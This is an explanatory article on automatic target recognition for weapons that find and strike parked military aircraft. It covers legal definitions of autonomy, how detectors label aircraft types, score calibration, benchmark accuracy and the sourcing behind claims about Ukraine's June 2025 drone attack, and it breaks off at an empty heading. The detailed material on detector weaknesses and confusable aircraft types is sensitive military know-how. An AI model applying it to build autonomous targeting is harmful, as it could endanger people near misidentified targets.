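# Autonomous recognition and attack of aircraft on the ground

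## What does it mean for a weapon to recognise an aircraft on the ground?

Automatic target recognition software finds objects in sensor data, usually pictures, and assigns them to classes of military interest. In a picture of an airfield, it can mark each aircraft's position and label its type, meaning a particular model such as the Tu-95 or Il-76 rather than a broad class such as "bomber". A drone or missile that carries the software can use these labels to steer. If the people who build and launch the weapon allow it, the weapon can also choose an aircraft and strike it without anyone approving the attack.

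The word "recognise" overstates what the weapon does. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, a September 2026 report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman described the process. A computer compares camera images with examples that people loaded beforehand, and adjusts the engines or control surfaces to fly at the match. It does not understand the scene as an operator would. This is also true of current systems, which mostly hold patterns learned from many images rather than the images themselves. They usually use a detector, a trained model that marks where objects are in an image and gives each a class and a confidence score. The score need not equal the chance that the answer is right.

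### Why parked aircraft

Large military aircraft are expensive, and air forces own few of them. Some, such as the Tu-95 and the Tu-22M3, have no replacement because production ended in the early 1990s. These aircraft are fast and hard to reach in flight, but on the ground they stay in one spot for hours or days, often in the open, because shelters big enough for a bomber are expensive and few bases have one.

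The same aircraft are unusually easy for machine vision to recognise. Their wings, engines and tail give each type a distinctive outline, especially from above. They stand on flat concrete or asphalt, whereas a tank might be under trees or against a ruined wall. Satellites, hobby photographers and air-show visitors have photographed these types for decades, so there are plenty of images to train on. The Institute for the Study of War, a US research organisation, surveyed Russian and Ukrainian work on AI drones in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). It named aircraft and armoured equipment as targets that such drones might attack first, before they could cope with the battlefield in general.

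Six types matter most to the subject:

- The Tu-95 is a Russian long-range bomber with swept wings and four turboprop engines, a design from the 1950s that now carries cruise missiles.
- The Tu-22M3 is a Russian twin-jet supersonic bomber whose wings pivot backwards for fast flight.
- The Tu-160, a four-jet bomber that also has pivoting wings, is Russia's largest.
- The A-50 is a Russian flying radar station, built on the airframe of the Il-76 with a large rotating dome above the fuselage.
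- The Il-76 is a Soviet-designed four-jet heavy transport, which civilian cargo airlines fly as well.
- The C-130 is an American military transport with four turboprops, in service with dozens of countries.

### The steps of an attack

An attack on a parked aircraft has six steps. A person or machine has to search the area with a sensor, detect an object, classify it by type, select it rather than a neighbouring aircraft, decide to use force against it, and strike.

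Software can perform all of these steps, but that changes how the decision to attack is made. A pilot who looks at an aircraft on a screen can ask whether it still flies, who is standing beside it, and whether the attack is worth making. A program that runs the whole sequence attacks once the label, the score and any other conditions its makers wrote in are met. The human judgement was made before launch and concerned a type of aircraft in a certain place, so nobody has judged the specific aircraft that the weapon hits.

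The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which governs such weapons in the American forces, treats a weapon as semi-autonomous provided that an operator keeps control over which targets it engages. Software may still acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot, and steer the weapon in the last part of its flight (terminal guidance).

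### Three ways to divide the work

Take an airfield with two Tu-95s and an Il-76 on the apron, and a drone on its way there.

With a *lock-on* weapon, the pilot sees the three aircraft on the video and puts a marker on one of the Tu-95s. The software then keeps that patch of the image in view and steers towards it, even if the radio link drops. The software does not have to be able to identify a Tu-95.

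With a *propose-and-approve* weapon, the software draws a box around each of the three aircraft and gives each one a label and a score. The weapon attacks only after the pilot confirms one of the boxes.

A commander sends a *search-and-attack* drone to an airfield with the instruction to hit Tu-95s. The drone scans the apron, finds an object that its detector labels as a Tu-95 with a high enough score, and dives at it without any person having seen the image.

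| Step | Lock-on | Propose and approve | Search and attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Person | Person or software | Software |
| Detect | Person | Software | Software |
| Classify | Person | Software | Software |
| Select | Person | Software suggests, person confirms | Software |
| Decide | Person | Person | Person, before launch and only in general terms |
| Strike | Software | Person or software | Software |

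Only the search-and-attack weapon is an autonomous weapon in the sense that matters for law and policy. The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, defines such weapons almost identically in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), as those that, after activation, "select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention".

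According to the ICRC, the weapon strikes when sensor readings fit a "target profile", which its earlier statement *Autonomous weapons* describes as a "generalized approximation of a type of target". In the airfield example, the profile is whatever pattern the detector has learned for the Tu-95. The user therefore cannot know beforehand exactly what the weapon will hit, or when. The commander knows that the intended target is a Tu-95 at this base, but not which of the two the weapon will hit, or whether the detector will mislabel the Il-76 as a Tu-95.

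Both definitions leave out the other two arrangements. The ICRC expressly excludes "locking on" to pre-defined targets, as well as tools that only help people decide. The Department classes both arrangements as semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft is such a group, so a weapon ordered to hit "those two bombers" can be semi-autonomous. A weapon ordered to hit "any Tu-95 you find" cannot, because by the directive's example, a particular model of aircraft is not a specific target group.

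The American definitions of autonomous weapons are based on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets rather than on technical sophistication (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The ICRC counts even mines as crude autonomous weapons, though the Pentagon's directive does not apply to them. A weapon is still autonomous if a person watches and can call off the attack. The Pentagon calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and engineers speak of a human "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop", where nothing happens until the person acts.

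The line is less clear in practice. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis on the US law and security site Just Security, describes a drone swarm sent against a specific tank formation that scouts had seen 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, which raises the question of whether searching for stragglers still carries out the commander's choice. The same problem arises more slowly at an airfield. A commander may select the two Tu-95s in a morning satellite picture, but if one leaves and another lands by evening, a weapon that looks only for the type will accept the new arrival as a target.

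A second weakness concerns homing weapons that find their target after launch. The directive treats them as semi-autonomous if tactics make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on. This condition is hard to meet over a crowded apron.

The same hardware can also be an autonomous weapon or not, depending on the rule or setting in force at the time. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drone from Anduril, an American arms company. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that a person still had to make the final call on each target. Nobody can determine from a drone's wreckage which rule or setting applied.

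These American definitions may soon change. President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but as of early December no revised text seems to be public.

### Why militaries want weapons that search and attack

A remotely piloted drone depends on radio to send video to its operator and receive commands. Jamming can break either link, and so can hills or the horizon. Satellite navigation can also be jammed. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Ukraine developed machine vision in response to Russian jamming and because drones were losing their operator's signal and missing their targets.

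That history supports lock-on more than search-and-attack. If the link lasts until the pilot has seen the aircraft, the pilot can choose the target and software can fly the rest of the way. Full autonomy becomes attractive when the link is likely to fail before the airfield comes into view, as it realistically could for a base hundreds of kilometres behind the front. Nearer the front, drones that trail an optical fibre are a simpler remedy, because jamming can't affect the fibre and a person stays in control throughout. Both armies turned to them in 2024 and early 2025. But the fibre has to stretch from the pilot to the target, so these drones are little use against a distant bomber base.

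Delay is the next reason, because pictures and commands sent through satellites or a phone network arrive late. An expert interviewed by UNN described software taking over where an operator cannot respond within fractions of a second. Bloomberg reported in June 2026, in a story republished as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that according to revised US targeting doctrine, the pace of future war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two statements are compatible because the doctrine is about future war and the official was describing the present.

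The argument that drones need autonomy for speed is weaker than it sounds when the target is a parked aircraft, because it will not dodge. A late command does harm in the last seconds of steering, which lock-on already leaves to software. The remaining argument is that autonomy reduces the number of operators needed. If fifty drones reach an airfield together, either fifty pilots have to be watching or a few people have to approve targets very quickly. Anduril advertises teams of drones under a single human operator, and the Institute for the Study of War lists less reliance on operators among the gains that Russia and Ukraine hope for.

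Some of the people who build these weapons are still wary. Irina Terekh, who heads the Ukrainian arms company Fire Point, told UNN that a human should make the final decision, although her company uses both in-the-loop and on-the-loop designs. Another person UNN interviewed warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could make an error and endanger civilians or friendly troops. He would have an operator guide it to the target area first.

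The ICRC observes that people supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, and that most of these weapons defend a position against missiles or attack radars and warships where no civilians are present. But if a drone needs autonomy because its link will fail, no one can supervise it or intervene when it selects and attacks a target.

There are reports that such weapons are already in use, but each rests on thin evidence. Just Security cites Ukrainian intelligence for the claim that the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, can choose and attack targets without an operator. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes two cases from 2026. In one, a Ukrainian developer said that ten drones had found and attacked Russian soldiers after losing their communications link. In the other, Ukrainian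 air defence commanders concluded that a Russian drone that had killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia was fully autonomous, because its remains included cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna. A missing antenna is good evidence that nobody could intervene, but weaker evidence that software chose the target, because a drone can also fly to a point that someone set before launch. None of these three cases involved parked aircraft. Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025 did, but accounts of it disagree about how much the software decided.

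### From image matching to neural networks

The first weapons to steer by images recognised places rather than objects. The American Tomahawk cruise missile of the 1980s compared camera views of the ground with stored images of points near its target, and the Pershing II ballistic missile did something similar with radar. A person had chosen the place in advance, so if a bomber parked there had since taken off, the missile would still have hit the same spot. Engineers were also trying to recognise objects, mostly by comparing a vehicle's outline or heat pattern with hand-designed templates and features. These programs worked on clear images but did badly when the vehicle was turned, half hidden or warmer than expected. The first weapons that chose their own targets therefore did not rely on images. Israel's Harpy drone, from the early 1990s, detected the transmissions of enemy radars and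 attacked them, and according to Just Security it arguably met the Pentagon's present definition of an autonomous weapon. A parked aircraft with its systems off transmits nothing, so a weapon has to find it by its appearance.

Neural networks made such recognition practical. In 2012 a network that had learned from labelled examples beat hand-designed methods by a wide margin in ImageNet, a public contest in labelling photographs, and military research followed. Chips small enough for a drone then allowed the networks to run on board. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia first used machine vision on its Lancet-3 drone in mid to late 2023. Ukraine demonstrated its own version in March 2024. Both systems could lock on to a target but needed a person to tell targets apart. By May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist was describing a Russian drone, then being tested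 in groups of two to six, that reportedly detected, classified and selected targets and needed no operator to authorise the strike. The United States has more than 300 military AI projects in development. In October 2026 its congressional auditors published a survey of officials on ten of them, including some that identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in the field.

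## How does a machine tell one aircraft type from another?

The search-and-attack drone in the airfield example dives once its detector labels an object as a Tu-95 with a high enough score. Whether it hits a bomber or a transport depends on how the detector chooses the label and how reliable the score is. Armies rarely publish this information about the weapons they field, but university researchers build detectors for satellite pictures on the same general principles, and they report in some detail which aircraft types are hard for their models to identify.

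### From pixels to a label

A digital picture is a grid of numbers that give the brightness and colour of each pixel. A neural network processes this grid through many layers of arithmetic. The early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and corners, and the later ones combine these into larger patterns, such as a swept wing with engines along it. Engineers call these responses features, and nobody writes them by hand. Instead, people box and name the objects in a set of pictures, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers are close to the labels people gave.

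The detector also has to locate the objects. Two-stage detectors first pick out regions that might contain something and then classify each region. *Balanced Hierarchical Contrastive Learning with Decoupled Queries for Fine-grained Object Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a newer design that starts with a fixed number of blank slots, usually several hundred. For each slot, the detector draws on features from across the picture and produces one candidate box, rotated to fit the object, and a score for every class. During training, the algorithm pairs each real object with one slot and trains the detector to label all the other slots "background".

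On the apron with two Tu-95s and an Il-76, three slots should each produce a box, and the rest should be classified as background. One of the boxes might have a score of 0.91 for Tu-95 and 0.05 for Il-76. Finally, the detector reports only the boxes whose highest score exceeds a threshold that its developers chose. A high threshold reduces false alarms (objects wrongly reported as the type sought) but increases misses (real targets that the detector fails to report). The right threshold depends on which mistake is worse, and that can't be determined from images.

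### Aircraft that are on no list

Most such detectors choose from a closed list of classes. Suppose the list consists of the C-130, the Tu-95 and the Tu-22M3, and the aircraft in the picture is an An-12, a Soviet transport with a high wing and four turboprops, much like the C-130. The network computes a raw number for each class, say 4 for the C-130, 1 for the Tu-95 and 0 for the Tu-22M3. A standard formula called softmax turns these into scores that add up to 1. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each raw number and divides each result by the total. For the C-130, that gives:

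e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 54.6 / 58.3 ≈ 0.94

The detector reports a C-130 with a score of 0.94. This score means only that the C-130 fits the picture far better than the other two types do. Because the scores for the three types must add up to 1, the detector cannot answer "none of these".

The "background" class does little to stop a network from labelling an An-12 as a C-130. The network learned that class mostly from concrete, grass and buildings, and an An-12 looks much more like a C-130 than like any of those. Many detectors score each class separately between 0 and 1 instead of using softmax, so all the scores can be low at once. But if the training pictures never included an An-12 marked as something other than a C-130, the network has not been trained to give it a low C-130 score. Some image collections add a class for "other" aircraft, but the network has to learn that class from examples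 too, and may not apply it to a type it has never seen.

### Why a score is not a probability

A detector's scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so about 80% of the boxes it scores at 0.8 are correct. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, and modern networks tend to be overconfident. Engineers can correct the scores after training by checking them against labelled pictures that the network has not seen. One common method divides the raw numbers by a constant before applying softmax. With a constant of 2, the raw numbers 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the C-130's score falls from 0.94 to 0.74. This does not change the label, so the An-12 is still misidentified.

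Some detectors are trained to give scores that measure something other than the chance that the type is right. In *LEVIRDet*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a large collection of labelled overhead pictures and a detector trained on it to give the correct class a score equal to the overlap between its box and the true one. A correctly identified bomber in a slightly loose box might therefore rightly score 0.8. They also point out that the score means something different in detectors that search for a written description, where it may reflect how well the picture matches the wording. A threshold of 0.5 therefore means different things in different kinds of detector.

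Calibration also holds only under conditions like those in which the engineers measured it. Suppose a detector trained on both types was calibrated at airfields where C-130s and An-12s were equally common. There, a score of 0.8 for "C-130" was right 80% of the time, or odds of four to one. At another airfield, nine out of ten aircraft of this shape are An-12s. If both types look the same as before, the odds fall to four to nine, so a score of 0.8 is right only about 31% of the time.

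### How researchers count right and wrong answers

Researchers score a detector by comparing its answers with boxes drawn by people. They measure the overlap of two boxes by dividing the area the boxes share by the total area they cover, a ratio called intersection over union. If both boxes are 40 metres square and one sits 10 metres to the side of the other, they share 1,200 square metres and cover 2,000, so the overlap is 0.6. An answer commonly counts as correct if the overlap is at least 0.5 and the class is right.

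Precision is the share of reported targets that really are of the type sought, and recall is the share of real targets that the detector reports. Suppose a set of test pictures contains five Tu-95s and the detector reports six. In order of score, the reports look like this:

| Score | Really a Tu-95? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
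| 0.90 | Yes | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.80 | No | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.70 | Yes | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 0.55 | No | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 0.40 | Yes | 4 of 6 (67%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |

With a threshold of 0.85, the detector makes no false alarms but misses three of the five bombers. With a threshold of 0.3, it finds four of the five, but two of its six reports are false alarms.

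Average precision (AP) condenses the whole table into one number. It is the average of five figures: the precision at each row where the detector found another Tu-95 (100%, 100%, 75% and 67%), and a zero for the bomber it never found. The result is 68%, usually written as 68 in papers. When the required overlap is 0.5, the measure is called AP50. A stricter version averages the results over ten required overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95, so its figures are lower and not comparable with AP50. The headline number in a paper is usually the mean over all classes, which can hide a very weak result for one class.

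An AP of 68 describes performance over all thresholds, whereas a weapon runs at one. It does not mean that 68% of the answers are right. A low AP can result from misses, false alarms, or wrong answers that score higher than right ones.

### The public image collections

Three public collections come up often in research on recognising aircraft from above.

RarePlanes (2021) contains photographs from the commercial satellite WorldView-3, with roughly 15,000 hand-labelled aircraft, and a much larger number of computer-generated pictures. Its labels describe features such as wing shape, number of engines and role, but don't name the model.

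The FAIR1M dataset contains pictures from China's Gaofen satellites and Google Earth, in which each pixel covers 0.3 to 0.8 metres of ground. It has 37 classes of ships, vehicles, aircraft and other objects. Small cars, vans and dump trucks make up over 70% of the labelled objects in its training set. Only ten classes are specific aircraft types, all airliners, and another class covers all other aircraft. These ten classes have 29,447 labelled examples, according to *Hierarchical Fine-Grained Aerial Object Detection* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

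MAR20 is the military counterpart, with 22,341 examples of 20 aircraft types in images from Google Earth. The types include the Tu-95, Tu-22, Tu-160 and C-130, but not the Il-76 or A-50. A detector trained only on MAR20 can therefore only miss an Il-76 parked beside the bombers or label it as another type.

### Results type by type

FAIR1M has two versions, which share a training set of 16,488 images. Version 2.0 has more than twice as many test images and adds 8,287 validation images, which researchers also use for training. The answers to the test images are not public. Researchers send their detector's output to an official server, which returns the scores, so they cannot tune a detector to the answers directly. These are the AP50 results that Chen and colleagues obtained with their own method:

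| Aircraft type | FAIR1M v1.0 | FAIR1M v2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 747 | 83.6 | 93.3 |
| Airbus A321 | 66.1 | 70.6 |
| Airbus A350 | 70.1 | 68.8 |
| Airbus A330 | 67.4 | 62.6 |
| Boeing 787 | 43.0 | 62.1 |
| Airbus A220 | 47.1 | 57.1 |
| Boeing 737 | 38.6 | 45.0 |
| Boeing 777 | 21.7 | 38.7 |
| Comac ARJ21 | 34.7 | 17.6 |
| Comac C919 | 23.4 | 11.9 |

The 747 is the only one of the ten with four engines, which are visible from above. The 777 is a large twin-engined airliner, like the 787, the A330 and the A350. Zhang and colleagues note that the 777 and 787 look very similar and that experts separate them by details such as wingspan and fuselage length. Neither detail helps much in a satellite picture. The smaller 777s have a wingspan less than a metre wider than the 787's, a difference of one to three pixels in FAIR1M. Both types also come in several lengths, and the longest 787 is longer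 than the shortest 777. AP does not show which types the detector mistook a 777 for, so similarity of shape is the likely but unproven explanation.

Chen and colleagues compare their detector with eight others on version 2.0, and all nine share the weakness, scoring between 92 and 95 for the 747 and between 35 and 44 for the 777. The two Chinese airliners at the bottom of the table probably have a different problem, a shortage of examples. The C919 entered airline service only in 2023, after FAIR1M appeared.

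In the published tests, detectors recognise military types much more accurately than civil ones. Zhang and colleagues report a mean AP50 of 86.2 on MAR20. They also merged the aircraft in MAR20 and FAIR1M into one 30-type test, on which their detector averaged 86.0 for the military types and 30.9 for the civil ones. It averaged 88.6 for bombers and 77.8 for fighters, which are smaller and more alike.

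The higher military scores don't establish that a machine can recognise a bomber more easily than an airliner. The military and civil pictures come from different collections, which may also differ in sharpness, choice of airfields and care in labelling. The number of examples does not explain the gap, because the civil collection, FAIR1M, averages about 2,900 per type and the military one, MAR20, about 1,100. The civil average also depends heavily on how researchers set up the test. Chen and colleagues' detector averages about 53 on the same ten airliner types in version 2.0 of FAIR1M, with different training data and test pictures.

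Zhang and colleagues also tried to train their detector on the features human experts look for. They described each type by attributes such as wingspan, length, wing shape and number of engines, and had the network use the picture to fill in words missing from the description. They also trained it on which types belong to the same family. Together, these additions raised the mean for the 30 types from 66.4 to 67.6. That small gain suggests that the obstacle is often the picture rather than the network not having learned which features matter.

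They then repeated the scoring with more forgiving rules. The mean rose from 67.4 to 78.9 when a label counted as right if it named a type with the same function, such as another wide-body airliner, and to 87.0 when any aircraft label counted. So much of the error comes from choosing the wrong type within the right group, and these detectors are considerably better at finding aircraft than at identifying their type.

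Some newer detectors don't need a fixed list of aircraft types. The user describes the target in words or supplies example pictures, and the detector looks for objects with matching features. *Beyond Open Vocabulary* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested such detectors on MAR20 without training them on it. Three detectors given only the type names had AP50 scores between 3.7 and 5.7. The paper's own detector, given 32 example pictures per type instead of names, scored 11.2. Detectors trained on MAR20 score around 85. In early 2026, therefore, typing "Tu-95" into a general-purpose detector was not a substitute for training one on many labelled pictures of Tu-95s.

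### Falling back to a broader class

A person who cannot tell a 777 from a 787 in a blurred picture can just say "airliner". The LEVIRDet project, published in June 2026, allows this kind of broader answer in both its labels and its detector. Its collection has 174,488 images and about 2.56 million boxes in 159 classes. The classes include 45 aircraft types, and about 102,000 aircraft have a label more specific than "aircraft". Many of the pictures come from FAIR1M, MAR20 and other existing collections, but the project's annotators added or revised more than 90% of the boxes. They gave each object the most specific label that the picture supported.

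The detector gives a separate score to each level of label, for example "aircraft", "bomber" and "Tu-95". It then caps each score at the lowest score among the broader labels above it, so "Tu-95" can never score higher than "bomber" or "aircraft". Finally, it gives more specific labels a small bonus and picks the label with the highest score.

Suppose the bonus is 5% for each step down. In a sharp picture, the three scores might be 0.95, 0.93 and 0.90. The bonus changes them to 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99, so the detector labels the object "Tu-95". In a blurred picture, the scores might be 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40. The bonus raises the last two only to 0.84 and 0.44, so the label is "aircraft".

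The fallback has a price, which Yang, Wang and colleagues measured by training a second version of the detector that treats all the labels as separate items on a flat list. They used a quarter of the training pictures and the stricter form of AP:

| Level of label | With hierarchy | Flat list |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 83.1 | 75.5 |
| Intermediate group | 72.0 | 52.1 |
| Aircraft type | 65.9 | 80.9 |

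The hierarchy improves the broad labels but makes the type labels much worse. Yang, Wang and colleagues defend this trade-off on the grounds that "aircraft" in a flat list covers only aircraft whose type nobody could tell, so the broad and specific labels compete with each other. That is a good argument for a detector that has to work at every level, but for a user who needs to know whether an aircraft is a Tu-95, the flat list was 15 points better. One possible reason is that training with the hierarchy penalises mix-ups between closely related types at only a quarter of the usual rate.

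In a weapon, the fallback would protect other aircraft only if the weapon's rules forbade attacks on objects labelled simply "aircraft". Otherwise, the weapon would still dive at the blurred object.

### Satellites, radar and low-flying cameras

The choice of training images can change a detector's accuracy even when all the images are taken from above. Yang, Wang and colleagues trained one detector design separately on three older collections and tested how well each version found aircraft in RarePlanes. The best scored 51.6 on the stricter form of AP and the worst 15.6. Their own detector, trained on LEVIRDet, scored 59.9. With a threshold of 0.5, its precision was 97.8% and its recall 89.3%. The only label in this test was "plane", so these figures don't measure whether the detector could tell a bomber from a transport.

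Satellite cameras look almost straight down, so they show a parked aircraft's complete outline at a known scale. Imaging radar sends out microwaves and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. In a radar image, an aircraft appears as a cluster of bright spots where metal edges and corners reflect the signal back, and the cluster changes with the radar's viewing angle. A detector trained on photographs has learned outlines, colours and shadows that look different in a radar image or don't appear at all. Researchers have therefore built separate collections of radar images, such as FAIR-CSAR, which according to Chen and colleagues divides ships and aircraft into 22 subclasses.

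A drone flying low towards an apron has a slanting view. A bomber's fuselage may hide one of its wings, and the next aircraft in the row may cover its tail. The sweep of the wings is harder to judge from the side than from above. The aircraft also grows in the picture as the drone approaches, and vibration or a poor camera can blur it. But the closer view can show propellers, engine intakes and markings that are too small for a satellite picture, so the satellite score does not show whether type recognition from a drone would be better or worse.

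Yang, Huang and colleagues took detectors trained on overhead imagery and tested them on image collections not used in their training. The results give a hint of how large the effect of a new view can be. AP50 scores were between 41.9 and 44.1 on HRRSD, which has pictures from above, and between 2.3 and 5.5 on VisDrone, which has pictures from low-flying drones. VisDrone shows mostly people and road vehicles, many of them tiny, so the objects changed as well as the view, and the scores cannot be used as an estimate for parked aircraft.

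For the same reasons, outsiders can't tell from public benchmarks how well fielded weapons perform. A weapon's developers may have a short list of targets, private pictures of exactly those types, perhaps of museum aircraft, and several seconds of video in which to check an answer. This could make the weapon more accurate than a research detector that sorts 159 classes in single images. But the weapon's software has to run on a chip small enough to carry. LEVIRDet's detector processes about 15 images a second on a powerful desktop graphics card, and a smaller computer would need a lighter model or more time. An outsider would need to know the weapon's list of classes, its threshold and its results on pictures from its own camera to estimate how often it picks the wrong aircraft. Even military trials measure that error rate only for the conditions in which they took place.

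## Has a weapon already chosen parked aircraft by itself?

No public evidence shows that a weapon has selected a parked aircraft that no person had chosen beforehand. The case people cite most often is Operation Spiderweb, in which the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU or SSU) attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones on 1 June 2025. The agency has said that artificial intelligence played a part in the attack, and some news reports that day claimed a much larger role for it. Most of what Ukrainian officials and the drones' maker have disclosed since then describes pilots flying drones at aircraft that planners had assigned to them.

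### The attack of 1 June 2025

Ukrainian agents prepared for about 18 months and brought the drones close to the bases in trucks. The drones were first-person view (FPV) quadcopters, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. According to Ukrainian officials, Ukraine used 117 of them. They mainly attacked bombers that launch cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities and also belong to Russia's nuclear forces.

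The drones reached four bases. The distances in the table below come from *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The losses come from *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) by Janes, a British defence intelligence company whose analysts matched video from the drones with satellite pictures from before and after the attack.

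| Base | Distance from Ukraine | Main role | Confirmed destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olenya | 1,900 km | Tu-22M3 and Tu-95 bombers | Four Tu-95s, one An-12 transport |
| Belaya | Over 4,000 km | Tu-22M3 bombers | Three Tu-95s, four Tu-22M3s |
| Ivanovo | 700 km | A-50 radar planes | None |
| Dyagilevo | 470 km | Bomber training and repair | None |

The drones meant for a fifth base, Ukrainka in the Russian Far East, never arrived, because munitions exploded on the way. Russia's defence ministry admitted that aircraft had caught fire at Olenya and Belaya but claimed that its forces had repelled the attacks elsewhere.

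### How many aircraft the drones hit

The SSU announced that its drones had hit 41 aircraft and destroyed most of them. *Ukraine Attacks Strategic Bomber Bases in Russia* (Lorenz and Piotrowski, 2025), written two days after the attack, reports that Ukraine's General Staff had confirmed only 11 destroyed bombers. By late June, Ukrainian security officials were claiming that 12 of the 41 aircraft had been destroyed, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* also puts the loss at about a dozen, based on officials' statements and imagery.

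| Who counted | Aircraft hit | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| SSU, days after the attack | 41 | Most of the 41 |
| Ukrainian security officials, late June | 41 | 12 |
| US officials, speaking to Reuters | About 20 | About 10 |
| Janes | 14, possibly 22 | 12 |

There is little dispute left about how many aircraft Russia lost, but there is still disagreement about those that were hit and survived. A small warhead can ruin equipment inside an aircraft without leaving a mark that a satellite can see. Cloud also hid some of the bases at first, and Russian crews may have cleared wreckage before the cloud lifted. Counts from imagery are therefore minimums. But the only source for the figure of 41 is the agency that carried out the attack.

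Even professionals who study these pictures sometimes disagree on the aircraft type. Janes identified the destroyed transport as an An-12. Nicholas Weaver (2025), in *Walking Into Spiderwebs*, listed it as an An-22, a much larger aircraft that also has four turboprops.

If the drones hit 41 aircraft, at least 76 of the 117 missed, failed, or struck an aircraft that another drone had already hit. On the lowest estimates of aircraft hit, that number is closer to 100. Ukraine hasn't disclosed what happened to each of these drones, and they could include any that lost their radio link and had to continue on their own.

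At Ivanovo, SSU video shows drones coming down on two A-50s, at least one of which had no engines. Trench Art's *Confirmed—Ukraine's Drones Blew Up At Least 1/7th of Russia's Flyable Bombers* suggests that both may have been non-flying aircraft that Russia kept for spare parts. Whoever or whatever chose the aircraft without engines did not require it to be able to fly, but the missing engines are not enough to establish whether a person or a machine chose it. A detector that has learned the shape of an A-50 will probably give one without engines a high score too. A pilot with orders to hit that particular aircraft would also have hit it, and planners may have wanted to destroy it for its spare parts, given that Russia has fewer than ten A-50s.

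### Where the museum story comes from

The strongest claim about the software came from Clash Report, a social media account that posts military news, on the day of the attack. It wrote that Ukrainian military intelligence had "scanned Russian bomber aircraft and trained AI to recognize them" the year before. It added that the AI had also learned to "execute automatic dive attack algorithms", and that the world had now seen the results. Euromaidan Press' *At least 150 AI-guided Ukrainian drones strike 41 Russian aircraft* quoted the post within hours. Taken literally, the claim comes close to describing a search-and-attack weapon.

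Many publications have repeated a version of this. Litnarovych, in *Museum Bombers Reportedly Helped Ukraine Strike Russian Air Bases*, identified the place as the museum of long-range aviation in Poltava, Ukraine, and the aircraft as the Tu-95, Tu-160 and Tu-22M3. His only source for the training was Clash Report. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) introduces the story with "reports suggest". The CSIS analysis attributes it to open-source intelligence and reporting. None of the three cites a named official or a participant who confirms it, so the repetition adds very little to the credibility of the original.

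GIPI's *Ukraine Trained AI for Its ‘Spiders Web’ Airfield Drone Attacks* reproduces an article by Steve Brown that cites an earlier Clash Report post from "July", presumably July 2024. According to Brown, the post said Ukraine's intelligence services were training AI on images from military museums so that drones could recognise enemy equipment, including Soviet-era bombers. He also cites Antikor, a Ukrainian news site, as reporting that military intelligence took hundreds of pictures of the Poltava bombers from every angle. It is unclear whether the Clash Report and Antikor accounts are independent.

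If the July post existed in that form, the museum work is more believable, because nobody could have invented that work afterwards to explain Spiderweb. But the post also weakens the connection with Spiderweb, because it described a project still in development. The statement that this project produced the results of 1 June came from the same account, on a day when hardly anyone outside the SSU knew how the attack had worked.

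That connection has other problems. Clash Report and Antikor both credit military intelligence (HUR), which belongs to the defence ministry, but a separate agency, the SSU, ran the operation. HUR could have handed over a trained model, but the SSU's head, Vasyl Maliuk, has described an operation in which almost nobody knew more than their own part, and no public statement from either agency mentions such a transfer. The dates also differ. Brown's account places the photography in 2023, while Clash Report's post of 1 June places the scanning in 2024.

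The SSU reported hits on A-50s, an An-12 and Il-78 tankers as well as bombers. A detector trained only on the three bomber types could have attacked an A-50 only by mistaking it for a bomber, so people, or a model trained on more aircraft types, must have guided the drones at Ivanovo.

Finally, museum pictures have uses that don't involve machine vision. A pilot who will fly at a Tu-95 only once, over a delayed video link, would want to study a real one first. Brown himself writes that the pictures helped to identify the bombers' vulnerable areas. Someone could easily have photographed the Poltava bombers to prepare for the attack even if no drone carried a program that recognised them.

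### What the SSU said about artificial intelligence

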